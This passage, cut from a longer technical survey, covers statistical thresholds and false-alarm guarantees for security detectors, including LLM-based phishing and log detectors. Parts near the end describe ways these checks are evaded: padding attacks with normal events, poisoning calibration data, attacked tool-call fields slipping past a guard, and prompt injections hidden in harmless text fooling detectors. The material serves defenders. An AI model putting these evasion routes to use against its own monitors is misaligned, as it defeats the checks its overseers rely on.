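Calibrated probabilities also let a team weigh costs. Blocking an email is worthwhile if

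p × cost of a missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed phishing email costs 50 times as much as a wrongly blocked one, the team should block any email whose probability of being phishing is above 1/51, or about 2%. If 1% of emails are phishing, this threshold corresponds to a score of 0.66 on the balanced scale.

Hu applies similar reasoning to whole models, with this formula for the average cost per text:

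cost = (1 − prevalence) × FPR + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Here λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B, with an FPR of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, has the lowest expected loss of the compared models when harmful texts are rare and both errors count equally. But at 1% prevalence its expected loss is 0.102, while that of a detector that never flags anything is 0.010. At that prevalence, OLMo is worth using at its default threshold only if λ exceeds 21. A higher threshold might make it worth using at a smaller λ.

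None of this puts a limit on false alarms. If scores were perfectly calibrated in use, blocking only emails with a probability above 0.9 would keep the expected share of false alerts below 10%. But a test can't establish perfect calibration, and the ECE can be low even when the scores are far off for the few emails that the detector blocks. To limit the FPR, a team should measure how often legitimate emails score above the threshold, which it can do even if the scores are badly calibrated.

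## Does an unusual likelihood mean an attack?

Recalibrating a score requires labelled attacks, and many teams have very few. They can instead train a generative model on normal activity alone and flag inputs that the model gives a low probability. Landauer, Onder and colleagues (2022) describe the deviations that such detectors find in logs as "possibly adverse", which leaves a person to decide whether each one is an attack.

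### How the detectors score an input

A log detector usually starts with a parser that removes the variable parts of each line, so "Connection from 10.0.0.7 closed" and "Connection from 10.0.0.9 closed" count as the same event type. DeepLog trains a neural network on normal sequences of event types. *ClusterLog* (2023) describes the usual rule for such models. The network reads a window of ten events and gives every event type a probability of coming next. The detector flags the actual next event if its type isn't among the most probable.

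This rule depends on rank, which can differ a lot from probability. Suppose the detector accepts the nine highest-ranked event types. If ten event types are equally likely after a login, it flags one of them even though that event follows 10% of logins. If a single event type follows 99.9% of backups, the detector still accepts eight others that almost never occur there. False alarms also add up over a session. If each normal event independently has a 0.5% chance of failing the test, a normal session of 19 events has a 9% chance of at least one false alarm.

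Later detectors use larger language models. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes LogGPT, which adds reinforcement learning and bases the reward on whether the real log entry is among the model's top predictions. CAPTAIN, from the first section, uses perplexity instead of rank.

Network traffic records consist largely of numbers, such as packet counts and durations. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on normal traffic, it should rebuild unfamiliar records badly, so the detector uses the reconstruction error as its score. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. According to *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), the model reconstructs an anomalous input as a "normal" version, and the score is the difference between the input and that version.

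These scores are not interchangeable:

| Model | Usual score | Relation to the model's likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-event model | log-probability of the sequence | exact |
| Flow, which maps data to a simple distribution by an invertible function | log-density | exact |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | lower bound on the log-density | never above it |
| Autoencoder | reconstruction error | none in general |
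| Diffusion model | reconstruction error or a lower bound | depends on the score |

For a VAE, which represents each input x by a random code z, the bound is

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the codes reproduce the input. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for the input, q(z | x), lies from the overall distribution p(z). The gap between the two sides varies from input to input, so a low score can mean either that the likelihood is low or that the encoder handles the input badly. Even an exact likelihood is calculated under the fitted model, which may differ from the real distribution of traffic.

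### House numbers and the middle of a Gaussian

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, the flow gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would flag the CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind it was trained on, before the house numbers.

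VAEs and a model that predicts one pixel at a time had the same problem. But a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs than to house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that models are particularly prone to this problem when the new data is "simpler" than the training data.

A Gaussian distribution shows how an input can have a high density and still be very unusual. With D independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1,

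log density = −(D/2) × ln(2π) − (x₁² + … + x_D²)/2

At the centre every xᵢ is zero, so the second term is zero. In a typical sample each xᵢ² averages 1, so with 1,000 dimensions the second term is about −500. The log density at the centre is therefore about 500 nats (natural-log units) higher than at a typical sample, so the density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times higher. But samples almost never fall near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Typical samples lie about 31.6 units from the centre, and the chance of a sample falling within 22 units of it is below 10⁻⁴¹.

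A traffic record with 1,000 independent features, all exactly at their averages, would be unlike any real connection. A detector that flags only low densities would still rate it the most normal record possible.

### Seconds or logarithms of seconds?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem goes deeper than poorly fitted models. Their argument uses the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function f turns a measurement x into f(x), then

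density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale at x. Stretching spreads the data out and lowers the density there, even though no information is lost.

Suppose connection durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. One engineer measures them in seconds, and another takes their logarithms, which is common for long-tailed data.

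| Duration | Density on the scale of seconds | Density on the log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 second | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 seconds | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first engineer's detector ranks the 0.01-second connection as the most normal of the three, and the second's ranks it as the most anomalous, even though both densities are exactly right. A third engineer could replace every duration with its percentile, which would make the density 1 everywhere, so the detector could not rank the connections at all. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to build an invertible transformation that produces almost any chosen ranking.

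They conclude that a density can identify anomalies only with further assumptions. Engineers make those assumptions when they choose features and scales. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging low densities is the best possible test if attacks are spread evenly over the chosen scale, but few teams would defend that assumption if it were stated explicitly.

### Corrections to the score

By the same lemma, an ideal detector would use the ratio of x's density among attacks to its density among normal inputs. This ratio is the same whether x is measured in seconds or in log-seconds, because the stretching factor applies to both densities and cancels. But the team can't compute the ratio, because it doesn't know the distribution of attacks.

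Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a substitute. They train a second model on copies of the normal data in which they have randomly changed some of the values, typically 10% to 20%. This background model learns general statistics but not finer patterns. The score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value suggests an anomaly. Their main example was bacterial DNA, where the task was to recognise sequences from bacteria that the model had not seen. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly looks more anomalous than a random normal input, so guessing scores 0.5. The plain likelihood reached only 0.626, because it mostly followed the share of the letters G and C in a sequence.

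The ratio raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for a model trained on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). Google's *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models* (2019), the team's post about this work, says the method was still not accurate enough on DNA for real use.

Simple inputs compress well and tend to get high likelihoods, so another correction subtracts the input's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), which proposes a competing method, compares these corrections on a VAE trained on the clothing pictures. The table gives the AUROC for five of the paper's eight outside datasets.

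| Outside data | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Each correction fixes the result on the digits but reduces an almost perfect result elsewhere to little better than guessing. A security team can't pick the right column in advance because it doesn't know what the next attack will look like.

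A typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose such a test and report that it detects the outside data in several of the hard image cases. For one input, the rule amounts to flagging x if

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over normal data and ε sets the tolerance. This would catch the centre of the Gaussian, which is 500 nats from the average when normal samples vary by about 22. It would miss a record with one feature 31.6 standard deviations from its mean and the other 999 at zero, because that record has exactly the average log density. The percentile trick also defeats a typicality test, as Le Lan and Dinh point out.

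### Is the model to blame?

Some researchers think the models are wrong about unfamiliar data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different models fit the same training data about equally well, so the likelihoods from any one of them are unreliable on other data. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath similarly argue that estimation error is a more plausible explanation for the image failures than a mismatch between likelihood and what people mean by an anomaly.

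A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would probably give close-ups of house numbers a density close to zero, because the process that produced the dataset almost never yields such pictures. Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that every input has positive density under the distribution of normal data, and no change of scale can make a density of zero positive.

The disagreement therefore matters most where attacks and normal activity overlap. Legitimate software may never send malformed packets, so a better model would help catch a program that does. But an intruder with a stolen password may log in during office hours and open files that the employee opens every week. A perfect model of normal activity would correctly assign this behaviour a high likelihood.

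### Logs and traffic compared with images

Logs avoid part of the problem because they consist of discrete symbols, so renaming the event types doesn't change a sequence's probability. But averaging per token makes the score depend on representation again. A log line with a total probability of e⁻²⁰ has a perplexity of 7.4 if the tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens, and 2.7 if it splits it into 20.

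The most probable log can also be a very unusual one. Suppose a server writes 1,000 events an hour, and each is independently a routine heartbeat message with probability 0.9 or a rare error message with probability 0.1. A typical hour has a log-probability of about −325 nats. The single most probable hour contains 1,000 heartbeats and no errors, at −105 nats, yet the chance of seeing it is about 10⁻⁴⁶. An intruder who stopped the server from recording errors would produce this log. It would have the lowest possible perplexity, but a count of error messages would catch it.

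It is less clear how often real attacks score like this. The failure isn't limited to images, since it also appeared in the DNA result and in the one CAPTAIN test set where attacks looked less surprising than benign entries. But image results are a poor guide to how often it happens in logs.

For numerical traffic data, the choice of units affects the anomaly score. Switching one feature from seconds to milliseconds multiplies its squared reconstruction error by a million, so that feature could dominate the score. Standardising the features helps, but *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) notes that making anomaly scores comparable between types of data has proved difficult.

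*Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) tested two models based on reconstruction error on messages between devices in electrical substations. Both had an AUROC above 0.87, and the paper concludes that this confirms reconstruction error as a reliable signal, which seems generous. At an AUROC of 0.87, a random normal message looks more suspicious than a random attack 13% of the time, and AUROC does not measure recall at the low FPRs that a busy network needs. Separation also varied by attack type, and models of message sequences were best at distinguishing replayed and impersonated messages.

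The threshold can make even a good score impractical. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) sets it at the 95th percentile of the training errors, so it flags 5% of the training data. If it also flagged 5% of new normal traffic, and one record in 1,000 were an attack, at most 2% of alerts would be correct.

### What the log benchmarks measure

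Most published results for log detectors come from a few old datasets. Two of these are HDFS, which contains 575,061 sessions from a distributed file system, 2.9% of them anomalous, and BGL, which comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) and *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) still test language models on these two. The labels in HDFS mark failures and those in BGL mark system alerts, so results on them don't show how well a detector finds intruders, who may try to make their activity look normal.

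The sessions are also very repetitive. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) found that with a random split, 99.95% of HDFS test sessions had the same event counts as some training session. They then tried harder splits, keeping all HDFS sessions with identical counts on the same side. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest. The table gives average precision (the mean of precision as recall rises) over five runs. A random ranking would score about 0.10 on the later part of BGL.

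| Model | HDFS, random | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network on event order (LSTM) | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Decision trees on event counts | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Decision trees on words in events | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |

Logistic regression, the simplest model, scored lowest of the four on HDFS with the random split and highest on new patterns. The scores on new patterns had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.24 between runs, so that ranking is uncertain. All four models were trained on labelled anomalies, so the drops are evidence about the benchmarks and don't directly measure likelihood scores.

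*TriCalRAG* (2026) reports that a version of DeepLog scored an F1 of 0.913 when the normal test sequences came from its own training data. On a held-out set of 120 sequences, half of them anomalous, it flagged 89 (74.2%). Even if it caught all 60 anomalies, it also flagged 29 of the 60 normal sequences, so its false positive rate was at least 48%. The sample is small, but this lower limit follows directly from the counts.

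A detector can score well on these datasets without a generative model. The code repository *anomaly detection log datasets* includes a rule that flags any event type absent from a random 1% sample of BGL's normal events, with a recall of 99.95% and a precision of 98.6%. On HDFS, comparing event counts gives an F1 of about 0.96. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2024), which accompanies the repository, concludes that most anomalies in six public datasets have little to do with the order of events. A model of event order can therefore score well on them without its handling of order being tested.

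The BGL rule also had an advantage, because it was trained on a random sample that included normal events from the whole period. In Xiao and colleagues' version of the data, 1,222 of the 2,746 event types first appeared in the last 30% of the log. A rule trained only on the earlier part would flag all of them, including any harmless ones.

Even the proportion of anomalies depends on how the log lines are grouped. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) lists several ways to group BGL's lines, and the anomalous share of the test set ranges from 8.7% with windows of 100 lines to 45.5% with sessions. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 63% with the 100-line windows and 94% with sessions.

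### Tests that such a detector needs

Rare but legitimate events should have their own test set, with a separate FPR. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an unusual maintenance job, one in 10,000 is an attack, and a perfect density model assigns both the same low likelihood. A threshold that catches every attack then flags ten maintenance jobs for each attack, so precision is 9% at best. *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression* (2011) reports an example from records of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Some of the strangest sequences came from processes that set up background services, none of which was the target of an attack. To build the test set, a team can collect updates, year-end jobs and emergency repairs, and keep some kinds out of training entirely.

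The test attacks should include some that resemble normal activity. In HDFS, 17 of the 16,838 anomalous sessions have the same sequence of events as some normal session, so no score based on that sequence alone can distinguish them from normal sessions. If a detector uses only event counts, the number rises to 316. Real intrusions that use ordinary administrative tools may overlap with normal activity much more.

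Padding an attack with normal events is also worth testing, because it can hide the attack by lowering the window's perplexity. Five attack events with a probability of 1/3,000 each have a perplexity of 3,000. If 95 normal events with a probability of 0.6 each surround them, the whole window has a perplexity of only 2.4, compared with 1.7 for normal events alone. A detector that also checks the short stretch with the highest perplexity in each window would still detect the attack.

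Finally, the team should test what happens when its "normal" training data contains attacks. It can add known attacks to the training data at, say, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, retrain the model each time, and measure recall on new attacks of the same kind. If an attacker's command follows only 1% of logins in the training data, that can be enough to rank it among a next-event model's top nine candidates, so the model may accept it. Contamination can also move the threshold. If a network scan made up 20% of the training records and had the largest reconstruction errors, a threshold at the 95th percentile would miss three quarters of the scan records.

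An attacker may not need to change the labels. Xiao and colleagues note that if a detector builds its vocabulary from the unlabelled logs it will later score, someone who can write to those logs can change the vocabulary before scoring begins.

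## Can the false alarm rate be guaranteed in advance?

A team with plenty of legitimate inputs can limit its detector's false alarm rate before deployment, even if it has few examples of attacks. The usual method is the conformal p-value, which compares each new score with the scores of known legitimate inputs. It works with any score, including a perplexity or a badly calibrated probability, but it assumes that future legitimate inputs are exchangeable with the ones the team collected.

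### From scores to p-values

The team first fixes the whole detector. It then scores n legitimate emails that played no part in training the model or choosing the prompt. For a new email with score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the email if p ≤ α, where α is the highest FPR the team will accept.

Suppose n is 999 and α is 1%. If four calibration emails score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the detector flags the new email. If the new email is legitimate, then under exchangeability it is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks when it is ranked with the calibration emails. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time. If scores are tied, the formula ranks the new email last in the tied group. This can only raise p, so the FPR stays at or below α.

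A p-value of 0.5% means that only about 0.5% of legitimate emails look at least as suspicious as this one, not that this email has a 0.5% chance of being legitimate.

With n legitimate emails, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm target of 0.1% requires at least 999 emails. With 500, the smallest p-value would be about 0.2%, and the detector would meet the target only because it could never flag anything.

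### The luck of one calibration set

The 1% in this argument is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The team has only one, and if its highest scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the team uses it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, if there are no ties, the realised FPR follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across possible calibration sets, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

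With n = 1,000 calibration emails and α = 1%, the realised false positive rate (FPR) follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, which has a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The FPR exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and 1.5% for about 7%. With 10,000 calibration emails, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 percentage points.

Neyman–Pearson classification gives a stronger guarantee, which is that the realised FPR is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The team sorts the n calibration scores and considers the k-th lowest as the threshold. The FPR is too high if at least k legitimate scores fall below the true cut-off for the top α of legitimate emails. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the probability of this as

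v(k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j emails out of n. The team uses the lowest threshold for which v(k) is at most δ.

Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values upwards, so that with probability 1 − δ the guarantee holds for every α at once. A team can change its target later without collecting new data. The table compares the three rules for n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, using one of Bates and colleagues' adjustments.

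| Rule | Calibration emails above the threshold | Average FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal p-value | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Adjusted p-value | 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The stricter rules lose some recall because their thresholds are higher. Neyman–Pearson classification also has a larger minimum sample size. According to *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α), which is 299 emails for α = 1% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%. More training data can improve the detector's recall, but it doesn't reduce this minimum.

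The Neyman–Pearson rule is usually the better choice when a detector's false alarm rate must be limited for one particular customer. A guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets may not hold for the set used to calibrate that customer's detector.

### Eleven scores are too few

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied conformal thresholds using 39,935 public emails. It compared a fine-tuned BERT classifier with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both prompted to return a probability of phishing. It calibrated the thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target false positive rate of 1%, and tested them on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 malicious or unwanted emails.

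BERT returned 1,176 distinct scores, but Claude returned only 11 and GPT-4o only 10. None of Claude's scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | FPR, conformal | Recall, conformal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

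The ordinary threshold came from a separate validation set. Recalibrating the scores with temperature scaling or isotonic regression did not change the results for either prompted model. Neither method can separate emails with the same score, and temperature scaling only maps the 11 score values to 11 others in the same order.

Claude's 4.0% false alarm rate is probably not due to chance. If the validation emails resembled the test emails, a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would almost never flag 4% of the legitimate test emails. The ordinary method may have flagged a whole group of validation emails with the same score, taking the validation rate past 1%. If so, raising the threshold by one score would have given the conformal result. Bista and colleagues point out that an ordinary threshold at the same boundary gives identical verdicts, so the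 conformal rule only determines which boundary the team uses.

Coarse scores can reduce recall by limiting the choice of thresholds. GPT-4o's available thresholds gave an FPR of either 0.1% or 1.5% on the test emails, so the conformal rule used the stricter one, which reduced recall by a third. Claude had the same problem at lower targets. Its recall fell from 72.9% at a target FPR of 0.5% to 4.0% at 0.1%.

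Averaging several sampled answers gives finer scores. With one sampled answer per email, GPT-4o returned 33 distinct scores and had a conformal recall of 28.5%, lower than without sampling. Averaging three answers produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, at an FPR of 0.5%. The team must also average three answers for each calibration email, because averaging changes the detector.

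Random tie-breaking is cheaper:

p = (G + U × (E + 1)) / (n + 1)

Here G is the number of calibration scores above the new one, E is the number equal to it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. GPT-4o's recall rose to 80.0%, with an average FPR of 1.1% on the test emails. But 17.2% of verdicts now depended on U, and two random seeds disagreed on 7.0% of them. That randomness is a serious drawback in a detector whose verdicts people have to explain or investigate, and three-run averaging seems the better option.

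At 2% prevalence, the conformal threshold reduced BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised precision from 70.7% to 77.6%. But BERT's ordinary threshold already met the 1% target, so the team could have made a similar reduction by choosing a lower target.

The study also maps p-values to actions, such as analyst review below 10% and automatic blocking at 0.5% or less. The false alarm rate for review or any stricter action is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 10%. At the company that receives 49,500 legitimate emails a day, that allows up to 4,950 of them to be sent to review or blocked.

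The recall figures may not apply to current phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are old models, and 71.3% of the "phishing" class is ordinary spam. A simple word-based classifier could also identify which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so the detectors may have partly learned or recognised the collections. The problem with ties doesn't depend on any of this, and a team can check for it in minutes by counting its detector's distinct scores.

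### When the calibration emails are not like the new ones

Bista and colleagues also calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on those from another. They used the Enron email archive, which has only message bodies, and the public email collection of the SpamAssassin spam filter, which includes full headers. BERT's FPR on SpamAssassin emails was 2.1% after calibration on Enron and 1.1% after calibration on SpamAssassin. GPT-4o's FPR on Enron emails was 1.7% after calibration on SpamAssassin and 0.1% after calibration on Enron. Claude's FPR stayed below 1% in both cross-source tests.

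If the probability of any set of legitimate emails differs by at most ε between calibration and use, the FPR is at most α + ε. This bound is often too weak to be useful. Suppose a new payroll system starts sending 5% of a company's legitimate email, and its messages look unlike anything in the calibration set. The detector could flag all of them, which would raise the FPR from 1% to about 6%.

Changing the prompt or model also breaks the guarantee, because the old calibration scores came from a different detector. The team has to freeze the new version, rescore the calibration emails and recompute the p-values. If the provider of a hosted model changes it without notice, the team may not know it has to recalibrate.

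Changing the prompt's contents can break the guarantee even when the model stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies this with conformal prediction sets, which list every answer that fits well enough and should include the right one with probability at least 1 − α. The target was 90%, but in one case the sets included the right answer only 63.0% of the time after the researchers showed the models a unanimous wrong answer.

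In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tried scores based on a model's internal activity. These scores gave a better trade-off between coverage and set size when the subject of the questions changed. Wang and colleagues do not claim that better scores restore the guarantee.

### Attacks in the calibration data

Some of the "legitimate" calibration emails may be attacks that nobody noticed. Like the network scan in the previous section, they usually raise the threshold, so the detector misses more attacks rather than producing more false alarms.

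Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect on six image datasets with a target FPR of 1%. When outliers made up 5% of the training and calibration data, the FPR was only 0.4%, and a clean calibration set would have let the detector catch about twice as many outliers.

Deleting the highest 5% of calibration scores is a mistake because it also removes legitimate inputs that happen to look suspicious. In the experiment, it raised the FPR to 3.6%. Bashari and colleagues recommend labelling the highest-scoring inputs by hand and deleting only the real outliers. With 50 labels, this recovered most of the lost detections at an FPR of 0.8%. Their proof of approximate control requires the number of labels to be at most α(n + 1), where α is the target FPR and n is the number of calibration inputs. At a 1% target,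 50 labels therefore require about 5,000 calibration inputs. The method also worked in some tests that didn't meet this condition.

An attacker can also lower the threshold. If someone gets 1,000 bland, low-scoring emails into a calibration set of 1,000 genuine ones, the threshold for α = 1% falls from the tenth-highest genuine score to the twentieth, and the average FPR doubles to 2%. The attacker might do this to make the security team lose patience with the detector.

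*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) protects prediction sets against an attacker who can alter at most k calibration items. The same idea works for a threshold. With 1,000 calibration scores and α = 1%, the threshold is normally the tenth-highest score. Altering five scores can lower it at most to the original fifteenth-highest. If a team uses the fifth-highest score instead, the threshold will stay at or above the original tenth-highest. This method can't protect against ten altered scores, because no calibration score is high enough. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also considers attackers who can change the training data.

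### Limits on other errors

Security teams often care more about the share of alerts that are false than about the FPR. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected value of this share in a batch of m emails. It sorts the emails' p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share, and flags the first k emails. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds with conformal p-values if the legitimate emails are independent, though again only on average over calibration sets.

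The guarantee can require a lot of data. If a detector checks 50,000 emails a day with q = 10%, flagging 450 of them requires p-values of at most 0.0009, which takes about 1,100 calibration emails. If there are only five attacks to flag, their p-values must be at most 0.00001, which takes about 100,000 calibration emails.

Other ways to combine p-values can fail. Fisher's method, for example, would merge a day's p-values into one test of whether the day contained any attack. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with three new emails for every calibration email, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one 20.5% of the time.

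Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no false alarm with any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the team makes the threshold stricter. For a code scanner, the loss could be the share of a file's safe functions that it flags. The team picks the least strict threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new input is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a flagged legitimate email and 0 otherwise, this gives the same threshold as the conformal p-value.

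Learn-then-test works even if the loss doesn't fall steadily. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above α. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a version that starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step until a test fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the last threshold that passed has an error rate of at most α.

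The choice of test matters a great deal when errors are rare. One common test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires

observed error rate + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ α

For α = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes more than 18,000 legitimate emails even if the detector flags none of them, while an exact binomial test takes 299.

Kotte also shows that some guarantees are impossible without leaving many cases undecided. Let μ be a model's average loss if it answers every case, and M the largest possible loss. To bring the average loss of the answers it gives down to α, the model must decline at least this share of cases:

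(μ − α) / (M − α)

If the model answers a fraction a of cases, then μ ≤ α × a + M × (1 − a), because the average loss on answered cases is at most α and the loss on each declined case would have been at most M. Suppose an agent gives the wrong verdict on 20% of security alerts and its owner wants at most 5% wrong among those it decides alone. It must pass at least 15.8% of alerts to a person, and more if its scores don't identify its mistakes perfectly.

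A limit on the FPR has no such floor, since a detector can always meet it by flagging less. But this lowers recall, as it did for GPT-4o.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. At the stricter targets, the three methods he compared certified between 51 and 80 of these combinations. He also moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where μ was above the target. The moved thresholds missed the target in 14, as did a method that adjusts thresholds after each answer. A monitor that saw the correct answer to every case rightly certified none of the 16. None of these tasks involved security, but the formula applies to any verdict that a model can decline to give.

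All of these limits are averages over every input, so the FPR for a small group of inputs can be much higher. If invoices make up 5% of legitimate email and the detector flags 20% of them but no other legitimate email, the overall FPR is 1%.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found a severe case in tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to send emails or make payments. On one benchmark, a method was meant to let through attacked fields amounting to no more than 10% of all fields. It let through only 2.9%, but these included every attacked field that set where the action went, such as a recipient or an account.

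To fix this, they set a separate threshold for each kind of field, and each threshold needs its own calibration data. They had 145 to 531 calibration examples per model for recipient-type fields, enough for a 1% limit. For credentials they had at most 22, and the lowest limit they could certify averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They pooled such rare fields with other high-risk ones, which restores a usable limit, but good results on one kind of field can again mask poor results on another.

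### Agents with several steps

An agent may classify network traffic in one step and identify the type of attack in the next. If each step has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one step fails is at most 10%, whether or not the failures are related. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this rule on a two-step system with six language models and two datasets. Each step produced a conformal prediction set, and both sets contained the right label in 92.7% of cases on average, above the 90% target.

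These guarantees apply to sets of labels. A set that contains both "benign" and "denial of service" counts as a success if either label is correct, but the agent can't tell from it whether to block the traffic. Li doesn't report how often the agent would have to ask a person for help.

Adding the error rates overstates the risk if the steps tend to fail on the same inputs. Li proves that it is safe to correct for this by subtracting the overlaps between pairs of steps, provided the chosen pairs link the steps without forming a loop. With three or more steps, subtracting the overlap between every pair can give a false guarantee. Suppose three steps all fail on the same 5% of inputs, so the error rates add up to 15% and each pair overlaps by 5%. Subtracting two of the overlaps gives the correct risk of 5%, but subtracting all three gives zero.

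Measuring overlaps also takes data. When Li audited joint failures on a large enough sample, the bound was 13.7% tighter than the simple sum, but with too small a sample it was looser. Using only separate certificates for each step and a bound on their overlap gave an average gain of 0.6%, which hardly seems worth the trouble.

The guarantee failed to hold when Li calibrated a classifier on one dataset and used it on traffic from the other. In all 12 tests, the prediction sets missed the right label 100% of the time, even where the classifier's top choice was right 78% of the time. But between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which a team can notice without labels.

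### New attacks and drift

A conformal threshold puts no limit on missed attacks, because the calibration data contains only legitimate inputs. Calibrating on known attacks could limit misses among similar attacks, but there is no reason to assume future attacks will be exchangeable with past ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that prompt-injection detectors missed most of the attacks that succeeded against live models. The detectors responded to harmful-sounding content more than to the structure of an injection, so an injection inside harmless text could get a low score.

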